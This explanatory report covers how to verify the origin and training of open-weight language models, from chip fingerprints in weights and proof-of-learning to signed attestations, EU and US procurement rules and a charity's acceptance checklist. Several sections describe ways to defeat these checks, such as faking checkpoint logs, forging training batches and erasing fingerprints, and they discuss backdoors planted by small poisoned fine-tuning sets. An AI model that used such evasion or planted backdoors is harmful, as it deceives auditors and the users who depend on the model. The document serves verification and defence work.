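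A match identifies only the chip that generated the starting values, and a developer could generate them on one machine and train the model on another. The fingerprint can also pass to later models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code is built on Hopper-era weights, but a small part of it matches the B200 or B300. If Alder Lab's starting values survive in Heron-8B, they may also be present in Pellworth's model, where they would provide no evidence about the eight processors that Pellworth rented.

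The weights also can't show where a chip was or who owned it. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* quotes White House official Michael Kratsios, who alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used GB300s in Thailand. K3's weights are consistent with either account. *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) notes that some Chinese firms use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, to which NVIDIA may export Blackwell chips. Unemployment Labs draws no conclusion about whether anyone broke export controls.

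A developer who knows about the method could defeat much of it by filling the rows of unused tokens with fresh random numbers before releasing a model, which would not affect ordinary answers. The faint resemblance in trained weights would be harder to remove. A developer could also fake a fingerprint, because anyone who can calculate what a 132-core chip would produce can use those numbers to start a model on any machine. Earlier in 2026, a senior US official told reporters that the government expected DeepSeek to remove signs of its chips from a forthcoming model, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. DePue found no usable pattern in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have removed it, but using different software to create the starting weights would have the same effect.

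DePue also estimated how many chips the runs needed, assuming that the chips that created the weights also trained them. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, two to compute an answer and four to work out the corrections to the weights. A model with eight billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. DePue assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 35% of that in practice, so finishing in 60 days would take about 400 chips.

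For Kimi K3, his best estimate is 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell GPUs, with a possible range of 1,000 to 8,000. For MiniMax-M3, it is 500 to 600, with a range of 200 to 2,000. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, which is consistent with the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. However, The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that the researchers are not confident in the counts. Several news articles give higher numbers, which seem to come from an earlier version of the report.

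### Re-running parts of a training run

A verifier can learn much more about a training run if the developer keeps a log. In proof-of-learning, a scheme that Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints at intervals and records the settings and data batches used between them. The verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training steps from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A thief who stole only the finished weights would not have this history.

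The verifier can't require an exact match, because different types of GPU round differently. A segment passes if the recomputed weights are within a distance δ of the logged ones. A thief can exploit this tolerance. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the thief starts from random weights at a distance of 50 from the stolen ones. The thief logs just over 500 checkpoints along a straight line between the two, each less than 0.1 from the next, and records a learning rate so small that training barely changes the weights. When the verifier repeats any segment, the weights stay close to the starting checkpoint and therefore within 0.1 of the next one, so every segment passes even though the thief did no training.

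A verifier could reject unusual learning rates or limit the number of checkpoints. Researchers have since published subtler attacks, some of which use artificial training examples to move the weights where the attacker wants. A smaller tolerance makes all of these attacks harder, which is why much of the later work is on making training exactly repeatable.

Srivastava (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, addresses this with rounding. The trainer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds each intermediate result, so two chips that disagree only in the last digits usually get the same number. This can fail near a rounding boundary. If the trainer's chip gets 0.2501 and the auditor's gets 0.2499, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.3 and 0.2. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor follows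 the record. The method reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Heron-8B is about 68 times as large as that language model.

An auditor who repeats the whole run and gets a different final model can use binary search to find where the two runs first disagree. The two sides compare hashes of a checkpoint from the middle of the run, then repeat this on the half that contains the first disagreement. With 540 checkpoints, ten comparisons are enough to narrow the dispute to one segment.

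Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, point out that storing the rounding decisions is expensive for the trainer. Their own tool moves the effort to the auditor by imitating the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. They give an example of how much chips can differ. The sum

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

should equal 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 gives 0.0020 and its L40S gives 0. The cause is the order in which each chip adds the products and the way it rounds between steps, and NVIDIA documents these only partly. Badash and colleagues sent the chips specially chosen matrices to work out the rules, then wrote a simulator that follows them. For three generations of GPU and three number formats, it reproduced multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices without a single wrong bit.

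The auditor has to know which GPU the trainer used, and the published tests don't cover Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. A CPU is also far slower than a GPU at this work, so an auditor could simulate only a small part of a long run. The simulator covers only matrix multiplication, so the software must still perform every other step in a fixed order.

An auditor who has the same type of GPU may not need a simulator. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests of models answering questions on dozens of combinations of hardware and software. With the settings fixed, the results were almost always identical to the last bit, and the differences between setups were consistent. Training across many GPUs is harder to repeat exactly. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that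 forcing exact repeatability slowed the training of a Llama model with seven billion weights on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. For one common way of splitting a model across GPUs, the available settings for repeatability cut communication speed by 64% to 89%.

Pellworth's fine-tuning took less than 12 hours on eight processors, so an auditor could rent the same hardware and repeat all of it. For Alder Lab's run, we assume 90 days of training with a checkpoint every four hours. If Alder Lab had faked 10% of the four-hour segments, an auditor would have to repeat 29 randomly chosen ones to have a 95% chance of finding a fake. That would take nearly five days on a cluster as large as Alder Lab's, which few auditors have. The auditor would also need to see Alder Lab's data, code and intermediate weights, which many companies would refuse to show anyone.

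### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could let the trainer keep those secrets, as FlashProve does for a model's answers. But each training step computes an answer, works backwards from its error and updates the weights, and a long run can have millions of steps.

The largest demonstration that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list is VeriLoRA, which proves one step of LoRA fine-tuning on models of up to 13 billion weights. The proof for the largest model takes about 250 seconds on an A100. At that speed, proving Pellworth's fine-tuning would take about 16 days on one GPU, assuming batches of 32 examples, or 5,625 steps. A firm might accept that wait for a product in a regulated market. The proofs would still have to link each step to the next. VeriLoRA, like FlashProve, also proves a whole-number version of the calculation.

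An earlier system could prove the full training of image models with tens of millions of weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a frontier model's training by such methods would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. For a 90-day training run, the proof would take more than 120,000 years on the same cluster.

Their alternative is to prove randomly chosen pieces of the run. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, data and starting weights. During training, the GPUs also hash selected intermediate results at every step. An auditor installs a device that records the traffic between the machines, because a developer working alone could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. Once the hashes are final, the auditor signs them and then reveals which steps it will examine, because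 a developer that knew the choice earlier could do only those steps honestly. The developer repeats the chosen steps and produces a zero-knowledge proof that sampled calculations agree with the hashes and the recorded traffic.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the developer's costs for a model with 405 billion weights, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Generating the proofs would cost extra. The developer would also have to temporarily store the model's weights from every step. Each copy takes 810 GB, so 100 steps would take 81 TB. Nobody has built the whole system. The researchers expect a working version to take about three years, and list 13 open problems. The design doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run, or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

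Random sampling suits claims about the whole run, such as how much computing power it used. If a developer faked 1% of the steps, 459 random checks would catch it 99% of the time. Sampling is unlikely to catch a few bad steps, though. If five steps out of a million used poisoned data, the same 459 checks would have a 0.2% chance of finding any of them, and a poisoned fine-tuning set can do damage with ten examples.

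### Reports signed by the chip

Hardware attestation uses a report signed by the chip, without repeating or proving the calculation. The chip's maker installs a private key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, the chip hashes its own firmware. A checker sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number, the hashes and its own identity. The random number prevents the machine's owner from submitting an old report. On some machines, the main processor can sign a similar report on the software it loaded.

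Such a report could show that genuine chips of a named type ran the container listed in Pellworth's signed record. If the training program also hashed everything it read and wrote, the report could tie the base model, the data and the finished file to one job. This would be much stronger evidence than a record Pellworth wrote and signed itself, and the checker would not need to see the data.

But the report covers only the software as it was when the machine measured it. If the job later loaded a poisoned library from a shared cache, as TanStack's release job did, the report would stay valid unless the measured program also checked the library. The report also doesn't cover other jobs. Pellworth could train an adapter on client files elsewhere and merge it into the weights afterwards. A checker would notice only by comparing the published file's hash with the output hash that the attested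 job recorded.

The checker also has to trust the chip's maker and the security of the key. The machine often belongs to the party under examination, which has physical access and plenty of time to attack it. Anyone who extracted a key could sign reports for chips and software that did not exist. Even a genuine report identifies a chip but not its location, so it could not by itself show whether a Blackwell GPU was in Thailand or China.

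Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a few companies control the technology, which makes it a poor basis for an agreement between countries that don't trust those companies. They estimate that designing new chips for verification and installing them in clusters would take six to ten years. In their own design, the auditor can record network traffic with a network card that signs its reports. The card would work on existing clusters, but they consider it weaker than a separate device that the auditor owns, because someone could tamper with the card's firmware.

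Software can provide some attestation on older GPUs. Ivanov (2023) demonstrated a system on NVIDIA's A100 that checks which code a GPU is running and protects the code and data from interference. Such schemes usually require the GPU to compute a value that depends on its memory contents within a time limit. Altered code would take longer to give the right answer. The system is a proof of concept for one type of chip, and verifying the training of a large model would require the same assurance for thousands of chips and the network that connects them.

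### Training data, and data the developer says it left out

Training data is harder to trace in the weights than an untouched row of random numbers, because each document slightly changes many weights and later documents change them again. It is still sometimes possible to show that a model trained on a particular document, especially if the document contains something nobody could guess.

Suppose one of Pellworth's client files includes a random eight-digit reference number. A checker gives the model the text before the number and measures the probability it assigns to the real number and to 9,999 made-up ones. If no copy of the file was in the training data, the real number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ranking first. A first place would be strong evidence that the model had trained on the file, but it would not show that Pellworth was responsible, because Alder Lab's data might have included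 a leaked copy. If the real number ranked 4,000th, the checker would have learned little, since a model can train on a document once without memorising it.

A checker with the training log can do better. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed what they called proof-of-training-data, which relies on temporary overfitting. A model predicts a batch unusually well right after training on it, and the advantage then fades. If Pellworth's log lists a batch between two checkpoints, the second checkpoint should predict that batch better than the first, by more than general improvement would explain. If it doesn't, Pellworth probably didn't train on the batch at that point.

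This works for the batches in the log. But Pellworth's claim that it used no client files is about the absence of data, so the checker has no batch to test. To support the claim, Pellworth would have to show that training Heron-8B on the logged data, and nothing else, produces the weights of its own model, and then let someone search that data for client files. If even one segment of the training were unexplained, client files could have been used there.

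Pellworth might also be able to falsify the log without changing the result. A batch affects training only through its gradient, the list of changes to each weight computed from that batch. If Pellworth could find an innocent batch with the same gradient as one that contained client files, it could log the innocent batch instead, and re-running the segment would not reveal the swap. Researchers call this data forging. In tests of known forging attacks in *namilus/usenix-2025*, the code for a paper at a 2025 USENIX conference, the gradients of the forged batches differed from the real ones by orders of magnitude more than gradients normally differ between runs on GPUs. A checker who recomputes the right segment with a tight tolerance should therefore catch these attacks, although better ones may appear.

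Hashes can support a narrow version of the claim. Pellworth could sort its documents by hash before combining them in a Merkle tree. To show that a file is absent, it would reveal two neighbouring entries, one with a hash just below the file's and one with a hash just above. An auditor would need to confirm that the whole tree is sorted, and the proof would exclude only exact copies.

A filter that looks for client names or similar wording would catch more. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a developer could prove that its data passed such a filter without showing the data to the auditor. The proof would show only that the data passed the filter, which could miss a translated letter or an invented question based on a real client's case. If Pellworth had asked another model to write its 60,000 questions from the client files, none of the files would appear in the training set,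 but the information might still reach the model.

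## Rules, contracts and licences that ask for proof of a model's origin

Pellworth may publish evidence about Heron-Tenancy-8B-Q4 because customers want it, but some laws, contracts and licences require companies to account for a model's origin. Companies can meet most of these requirements with a document they write about themselves. In EU law, a general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, as large language models can. A high-risk system has a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, or forms part of certain regulated products.

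| Rule | Who must show what | To whom | By when | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's provider: how it trained the model, and on what data | The EU's AI Office on request, companies that build on the model, and the public (a summary of the data) | Since 2 August 2025, or by 2 August 2027 for models released earlier | Documents the provider writes |
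| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider: the technical file described in Annex IV | National authorities, on request, for ten years | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | A written file with signed test reports |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The product's manufacturer: a list of software components | Market surveillance authorities, on request | 11 December 2027 | A machine-readable list |
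| US General Services Administration clause | The main contractor: that it favoured American systems, and any changes to the model for a foreign government | The contracting officer | Since 19 October 2026, in new solicitations | Suppliers' assurances and records of checks |
| Kimi K2.5 licence | Large commercial users: the model's name | The product's users | As long as the product uses the model | A visible label |

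None of these rules calls for a signed record tied to the hash of the model's files.

### The EU's documentation duties

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, Alder Lab would have to describe Heron-8B's architecture and size, its training method, the origin of its training data and the computing power used to train it. It would keep this file for the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for general-purpose models, and give a shorter version to companies that build on the model. It would also publish a summary of the training content using the Commission's template.

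The Act places lighter duties on providers of open models. If Alder Lab releases Heron-8B under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights and architecture, it doesn't have to prepare either version of the file, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to treat it as a systemic risk. Alder Lab must still produce the public summary. Pellworth, which downloaded Heron-8B from a hub, may therefore receive less documentation than a company that pays for access to a closed model.

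Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. It then has to document only its own changes. If Heron-8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, the training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Pellworth's three passes over 60,000 questions and answers, at 500 tokens each, come to 90 million tokens and about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Pellworth, like most people who fine-tune, merge or quantize open models, has no documentation duty under these rules, even though a fine-tuning run far smaller than Pellworth's can plant a backdoor.

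Pellworth's customers may still need its records. Suppose a firm builds Heron-Tenancy into a system that helps a tribunal interpret tenancy law, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Annex IV requires the firm to explain which third-party models it used and how it changed them, and to describe the training data and its origin. Clubic, a French technology site, notes that a company that downloads a model from Hugging Face inherits the uploader's gaps in knowledge and remains exposed if the uploader lied. Small companies can use a simplified form, but Clubic says they still have to prove the origin of third-party components.

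The test reports in the file must be dated and signed by the people responsible, but a signature doesn't tie a report to a particular set of weights. Clubic suggests adding the scores from Cisco's Model Provenance Kit to the file. These could support the claim that Heron-Tenancy descends from Heron-8B, but they wouldn't provide any information about the tenancy questions.

The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Listed uses such as the tribunal's now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

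### Bills of materials in guidance and law

Governments have mostly recommended AI bills of materials without requiring them. In 2025 the G7 cybersecurity working group published a shared vision for extending software bills of materials to AI. The same year, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a draft, *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials*, which would add a hash for each component to the fields the US government recommended in 2021.

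The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, but it requires little detail. Manufacturers of products with digital elements will have to list at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the components that a product uses directly. A company that sells a program containing Heron-Tenancy could list Heron-Tenancy without mentioning Heron-8B. It isn't certain that model weights count as a software component. Manufacturers don't have to publish the list.

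### The American clause on national origin

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for US government agencies. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from March, would have let contractors use only "American AI Systems", defined as those "developed and produced in the United States". It would also have banned any AI component that a non-US entity had manufactured, developed or controlled, and required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system they used on it.

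The definition left unclear, for example, whether a version of Alibaba's Qwen that an American company fine-tuned on American servers would have counted as developed in the United States, though the original weights would surely have been a foreign component. Read literally, the ban also covered a tokenizer or a small image encoder from abroad. To comply, a contractor would have had to trace each model's full ancestry, but most models on Hugging Face don't name a parent.

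After objections from industry, GSA published a revised draft in June and took comments until 3 August. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the ban became a duty to "maximize" the use of models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate free of foreign control. Incidental foreign components, such as open-source software and published research, became acceptable if they brought no security or control risk. Contractors would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Because the strongest tests of a model's descent compare weights, the government would often have to take a contractor's claim about descent on trust.

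PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the risk-based approach to foreign ownership but called the duties that contractors would have to pass on to developers of open-weight models unworkable. A developer who uploads a model to a hub usually has no contract with the people who download it. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

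GSA issued the final clause on 28 September as a deviation from its own regulations, which let it take effect before formal rulemaking. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Contractors must still maximize their use of American systems. After due diligence, they must also disclose whether anyone modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. A contractor using a Chinese base model would have to find out whether the developer had trained it to follow Chinese censorship rules, and whether later training had undone this.

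Under the final clause, contractors don't have to pass the rules on origin and foreign control down to suppliers of fully open models or open-source components. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a fully open model has its architecture, weights, code and datasets available for public inspection, whereas an open-weight model has its weights published but not its training code and data. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* notes that the exception doesn't cover open-weight models. The best-known Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, are open-weight.

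The difference may matter less than it appears. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a contractor downloads Qwen and runs it on its own American servers, Alibaba handles no government data, so the duties would not pass down to it. The contractor would still have to justify choosing Qwen under its duty to maximize use of American systems, and "maximize" sets no clear limit.

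Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says contractors can demonstrate due diligence with subcontractors' attestations and existing audit or certification documents. These attestations are written assurances and, unlike in-toto attestations, need not identify a model by its hash. If a supplier is wrong about its model's ancestry, a contractor with complete paperwork can still give the government a false answer. Contractors must also give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model and report a material violation within 72 hours of learning of it.

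The US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 bars DeepSeek's models from intelligence agencies' systems, according to Stemler and Fordyce in *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility*. They also cite the Pentagon's list of supply-chain risks, which has a category for foreign ownership, control or influence. Stemler and Fordyce work for Cisco, which develops the Model Provenance Kit, so they have an interest in demand for such tools. But they are right that an organisation can't enforce a policy on origin if it can't tell where its models came from. A ban on DeepSeek is much harder to apply to a merged model with a new name and a DeepSeek parent than to a file called DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

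### What "from scratch" means

South Korea's project to build national AI models required teams to train them from scratch. Upstage was accused of breaking this rule by copying GLM's weights. Everyone accepted that copying them would have broken the rule, but the two sides disagreed about whether Upstage had done so. The case of Naver Cloud, another of the five teams, was about what the rule meant. Naver had trained its own language model but used an image encoder with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. In January 2026 the science ministry dropped Naver from the project. It held that a team may use an open design but has to reset the weights and train them itself.

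"From scratch" could have had at least three meanings, which give different results for ordinary ways of building a model.

| How the team built the model | No copied weights in the language model | No copied weights anywhere | No copied weights, and no text written by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own weights in a borrowed design | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Own language model with another company's image encoder | Passes | Fails | Fails |
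| Own weights, trained partly on another model's answers | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Fine-tuned copy of another model | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The decision on Naver fits the meaning "no copied weights anywhere". Each meaning needs different evidence. Comparing weights can reveal a copied encoder but not training text written by another model. To find that text, a checker needs the data and the training records. Hardly any team could meet the strictest meaning, because text from the web now includes a great deal of unlabelled AI writing. GSA's phrase "developed, managed, and operated" is open to the same interpretations.

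### Composer 2 and the Kimi K2.5 licence

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, released a model called Composer 2. Its launch materials named no outside base model. Users soon reported that they had used the editor's setting for OpenAI's address to find a model name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user asked the company to confirm or deny this and to explain why it hadn't displayed the Kimi name.

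Cursor's executives then acknowledged that Composer 2 had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss". Moonshot backed Cursor's account and said Cursor had used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorized commercial partnership. Fireworks AI also describes Composer 2 as built on Kimi K2.5, with continued pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning.

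Kimi K2.5 has a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, quoted in the forum post. A company that uses the model "or any derivative works thereof" in a commercial product must prominently display the model's name if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, well above the limit. But a copyright owner can agree different terms with a commercial partner, and it's unclear from the companies' statements whether the display requirement applied to Cursor.

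The quoted clause requires a label in the product, so a statement in a launch post or model card would not satisfy it. The clause does not apply to smaller companies. A fine-tuned copy of Kimi K2.5 is presumably a derivative work, but a model trained only on Kimi's answers might not be.

Because Cursor offers Composer 2 only as a service, Cisco's kit couldn't identify the model's relation to Kimi, although Clubic writes that it now would. An outsider could have compared the two models' answers, but Cursor's hidden instructions and added training would have made the comparison harder. Customers learned of the relation because a name leaked and Cursor admitted it.

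Lee Robinson of Cursor said at the time that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the finished model. On that figure, Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot, or nine times the EU's threshold for a modifier, and would have to document its changes for the AI Office if it offered Composer 2 in the EU. Despite that extra training, Composer 2 still descends from a Chinese model. Its successor, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

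### Whether a Chinese base model is a risk in itself

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, so Composer 2 isn't a rare case. According to Semafor, the Trump administration is still debating what to do about such models. Some officials fear that heavy use of them would gradually draw Americans towards Beijing's view of the world, and that they might contain backdoors that send out users' information, though Semafor notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of backdoors.

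The lack of evidence of tampering is only mildly reassuring, because a buyer can't reliably test for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The best argument for judging a model by its origin is that when tests can't rule out tampering, it makes sense to ask who had the chance to tamper and which government could order them to.

Critics of origin rules would rather regulate how companies use a model. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia wrote to GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Jane Horvath, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn, told Semafor that Chinese open models are raw materials and questioned whether banning them makes sense. The risk also depends on where a model runs. A Chinese company that hosts a model receives its users' questions, and Chinese authorities might compel it to hand them over. A model downloaded to an American server sends nothing back unless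 someone connects it to tools that can. Even a downloaded model carries some risk if Cohere's disputed account of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is right.

A model's country of origin also doesn't reliably show who last changed it. An attacker could poison an American model as cheaply as Paxton-Fear did and upload the result under an American name. A rule that relies on declarations also puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because a contractor that admits to using a Chinese base model has to justify it, while one that says nothing may never have to.

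Rules that judge a model by its behaviour also have problems of definition. GSA's final clause reserves the government's right to test models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant. She worried that officials could call content ideological as a pretext for refusing a supplier.

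In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, tested whether a model trained on a Chinese model's outputs inherits its censorship. The teacher model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which either refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to China. CTGT's researchers compared the teacher and student on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt about China, such as one about Tiananmen Square, and a similar one that didn't mention China, which helps separate censorship of Chinese topics from general caution. AI models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged the answers.

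When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, a DeepSeek model claimed that there was no evidence they existed. The student model answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The researchers concluded that the censorship had not carried over to the student.

The study covers one teacher model and one student model, and it doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The researchers didn't test prompts that might trigger general safety rules. Even if the student had given no censored answers to the 152 questions about China, its true censorship rate could be as high as about 2%. CTGT sells distilled models, so it benefits if customers worry less about distillation, although Semafor reports that the ones it sells don't use Chinese models.

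CTGT built the student for financial work. If most of its training text was about cash flows and options pricing, it had little opportunity to copy DeepSeek's answers on politics. It could still have picked up the censorship through subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's traits from unrelated text. But Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found this effect mainly when the teacher and student had started from the same or a closely matched model. If CTGT's student started from a different model, one would not expect it to inherit the censorship this way.

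The result is also weak evidence about fine-tuned copies such as Composer 2. Fine-tuning can leave a model's earlier behaviours in place if the new data doesn't address them, and the CTGT study did not test a fine-tuned copy or look for backdoors. An official who accepted its result could reasonably exempt distilled students from a rule on Chinese models and keep the rule for fine-tuned copies, but a contracting officer would then need evidence of a model's descent to tell the two apart.

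## Deciding whether to accept a model, and tracing it later

Most organisations that download an open model have no legal duty to trace it, but they still have to decide whether to run it. For example, Marram Advice, an invented charity with 30 staff, wants to run Pellworth's Heron-Tenancy model on its own server to answer tenants' questions. Pellworth has uploaded the 16-bit weights at Marram's request, as an unsigned 16 GB download. Marram's engineer plans to make an 8-bit copy that fits the charity's graphics card.

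Companies that sell access to closed models usually supply filters and monitoring, but Marram has to supply its own. Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote a joint paper for organisations in this position, which Scovetta (2026) announced on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The two companies sort the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. According to Help Net Security, they advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior".

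### The order of the checks

Provenance checks come before testing partly because test results apply only to the files tested. If Marram spent two weeks grading answers and then found that the files were not Pellworth's, it would have to start again. Hashing the download first takes about eight seconds at 2 GB per second. Testing also requires loading the model, which would run any malware in a pickle file.

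Marram's engineer works in this order:

1. Find the name of Pellworth's account on Pellworth's own website, and download the model by commit hash.
2. Read the list of files before opening any of them. Refuse pickle files and bundled Python code, and ask Pellworth for safetensors files if necessary.
3. Hash every file, and check the signature and the signer if there is a signature.
4. Read any signed production records, then compare the weights with those of Heron-8B, the parent that Pellworth names.
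5. Make the 8-bit copy and test it on a machine without network access.
6. Sign the copy and place it in the store from which the server loads models.

Refusing pickle files is simpler than relying on a scanner. *Sign Your Weights*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, reports that security researchers disclosed seven ways around the PickleScan scanner during 2025.

Bin Adil and Aamir designed their weight-comparison tool to read only 100 to 300 MB of a model with seven billion weights, at most about 2% of the file.

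The conversion comes before the behaviour tests because quantization can weaken a model's safety training. The tests could include Microsoft's backdoor scanner, which needs no extra training of the model. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner returns a ranked list of possible triggers, so someone still has to judge whether they are real. The scanner may not support the 8-bit format, in which case Marram would have to scan the 16-bit weights.

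Marram could also use Model Risk Bench, a free set of evaluations that NVIDIA released on 1 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that a public leaderboard for model safety now uses the same list of risks and tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. Testing only harmful requests would favour a model that refuses everything. A good score for Heron-8B on the leaderboard would be weak evidence about the safety of Pellworth's version.

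The amount of testing needed depends on how the model will be used. Marram's model will draft answers for an adviser to read, and it will have no access to the internet or to passwords. A backdoor therefore could not make it disclose passwords, but could still do harm by making it give wrong legal advice.

### What to record

Companies often copy models from a hub into their own storage with a script that verifies nothing, according to tianpan.co. If they didn't record the original's hashes, they can't tell later whether the internal copy still matches it. Marram can avoid this by keeping one page of notes that includes the hashes.

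| Entry | What Marram writes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Hub, account name, commit hash, date | Fetching the same version again |
| Files | SHA-256 hash of every file on arrival | Detecting later changes, and recognising a file named in a warning |
| Signature | None, and Pellworth has never signed a model | Knowing what to expect next time |
| Stated parent | Heron-8B version 2, with the hash of Alder Lab's manifest | Responding if someone finds a fault in Heron-8B |
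| Evidence for the parent | Similarity of 0.999, against 0.02 or less for unrelated models | Judging how far to trust the stated parent |
| Conversion | Program version, compiler, settings, hash of the result | Repeating the conversion |
| Tests | Questions, results, hash of the file tested | Knowing which file the results cover |
| Decision | Who accepted the model, for what use, and the open risks | Reviewing the decision |

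People are most likely to leave out the parent model's entry. If a researcher finds a fault in Heron-8B, the warning will name Heron-8B and probably not Pellworth's model.

### When there is no signature

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording a missing signature as an open risk, which means keeping it on a list of known problems, with a named owner, until somebody resolves it. Marram's entry might read, "We cannot confirm that these are the files Pellworth released."

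The right response to a missing signature also depends on whether the publisher normally signs its releases. Alder Lab does, so an unsigned copy of Heron-8B should stop the acceptance process. Pellworth has never signed anything, so a missing signature on one of its models is not evidence of tampering.

Marram can close most of the gap with one phone call. It hashes its list of file hashes, calls the number on Pellworth's website, and asks Pellworth to hash the original files the same way and read out the result. If the 64 characters match, nobody altered the files on the hub or during the download. An attacker would have to control Pellworth's own machines to defeat this check. Better still, Pellworth could sign the files with free software.

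If Pellworth doesn't answer, the comparison with Alder Lab's signed Heron-8B at least rules out a wholesale substitution. Marram could then accept the model only for drafting and leave the risk unresolved, or build its own version from the signed Heron-8B.

### Who signs the converted copy

Marram should sign the 8-bit copy, because Marram made it and Pellworth can't vouch for a conversion it didn't see. The signature would mean that Marram made the file from inputs with the listed hashes, using the listed settings.

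The signature is useful only if the people who can replace the file can't also sign it. According to tianpan.co, companies that check who can write to their model storage usually find that every data scientist can, along with several automated accounts and a training job with administrator rights. Marram should therefore give the signing identity to a separate conversion job, which signs the file after the checks pass. The server's start-up script then verifies the signature and stops if verification fails.

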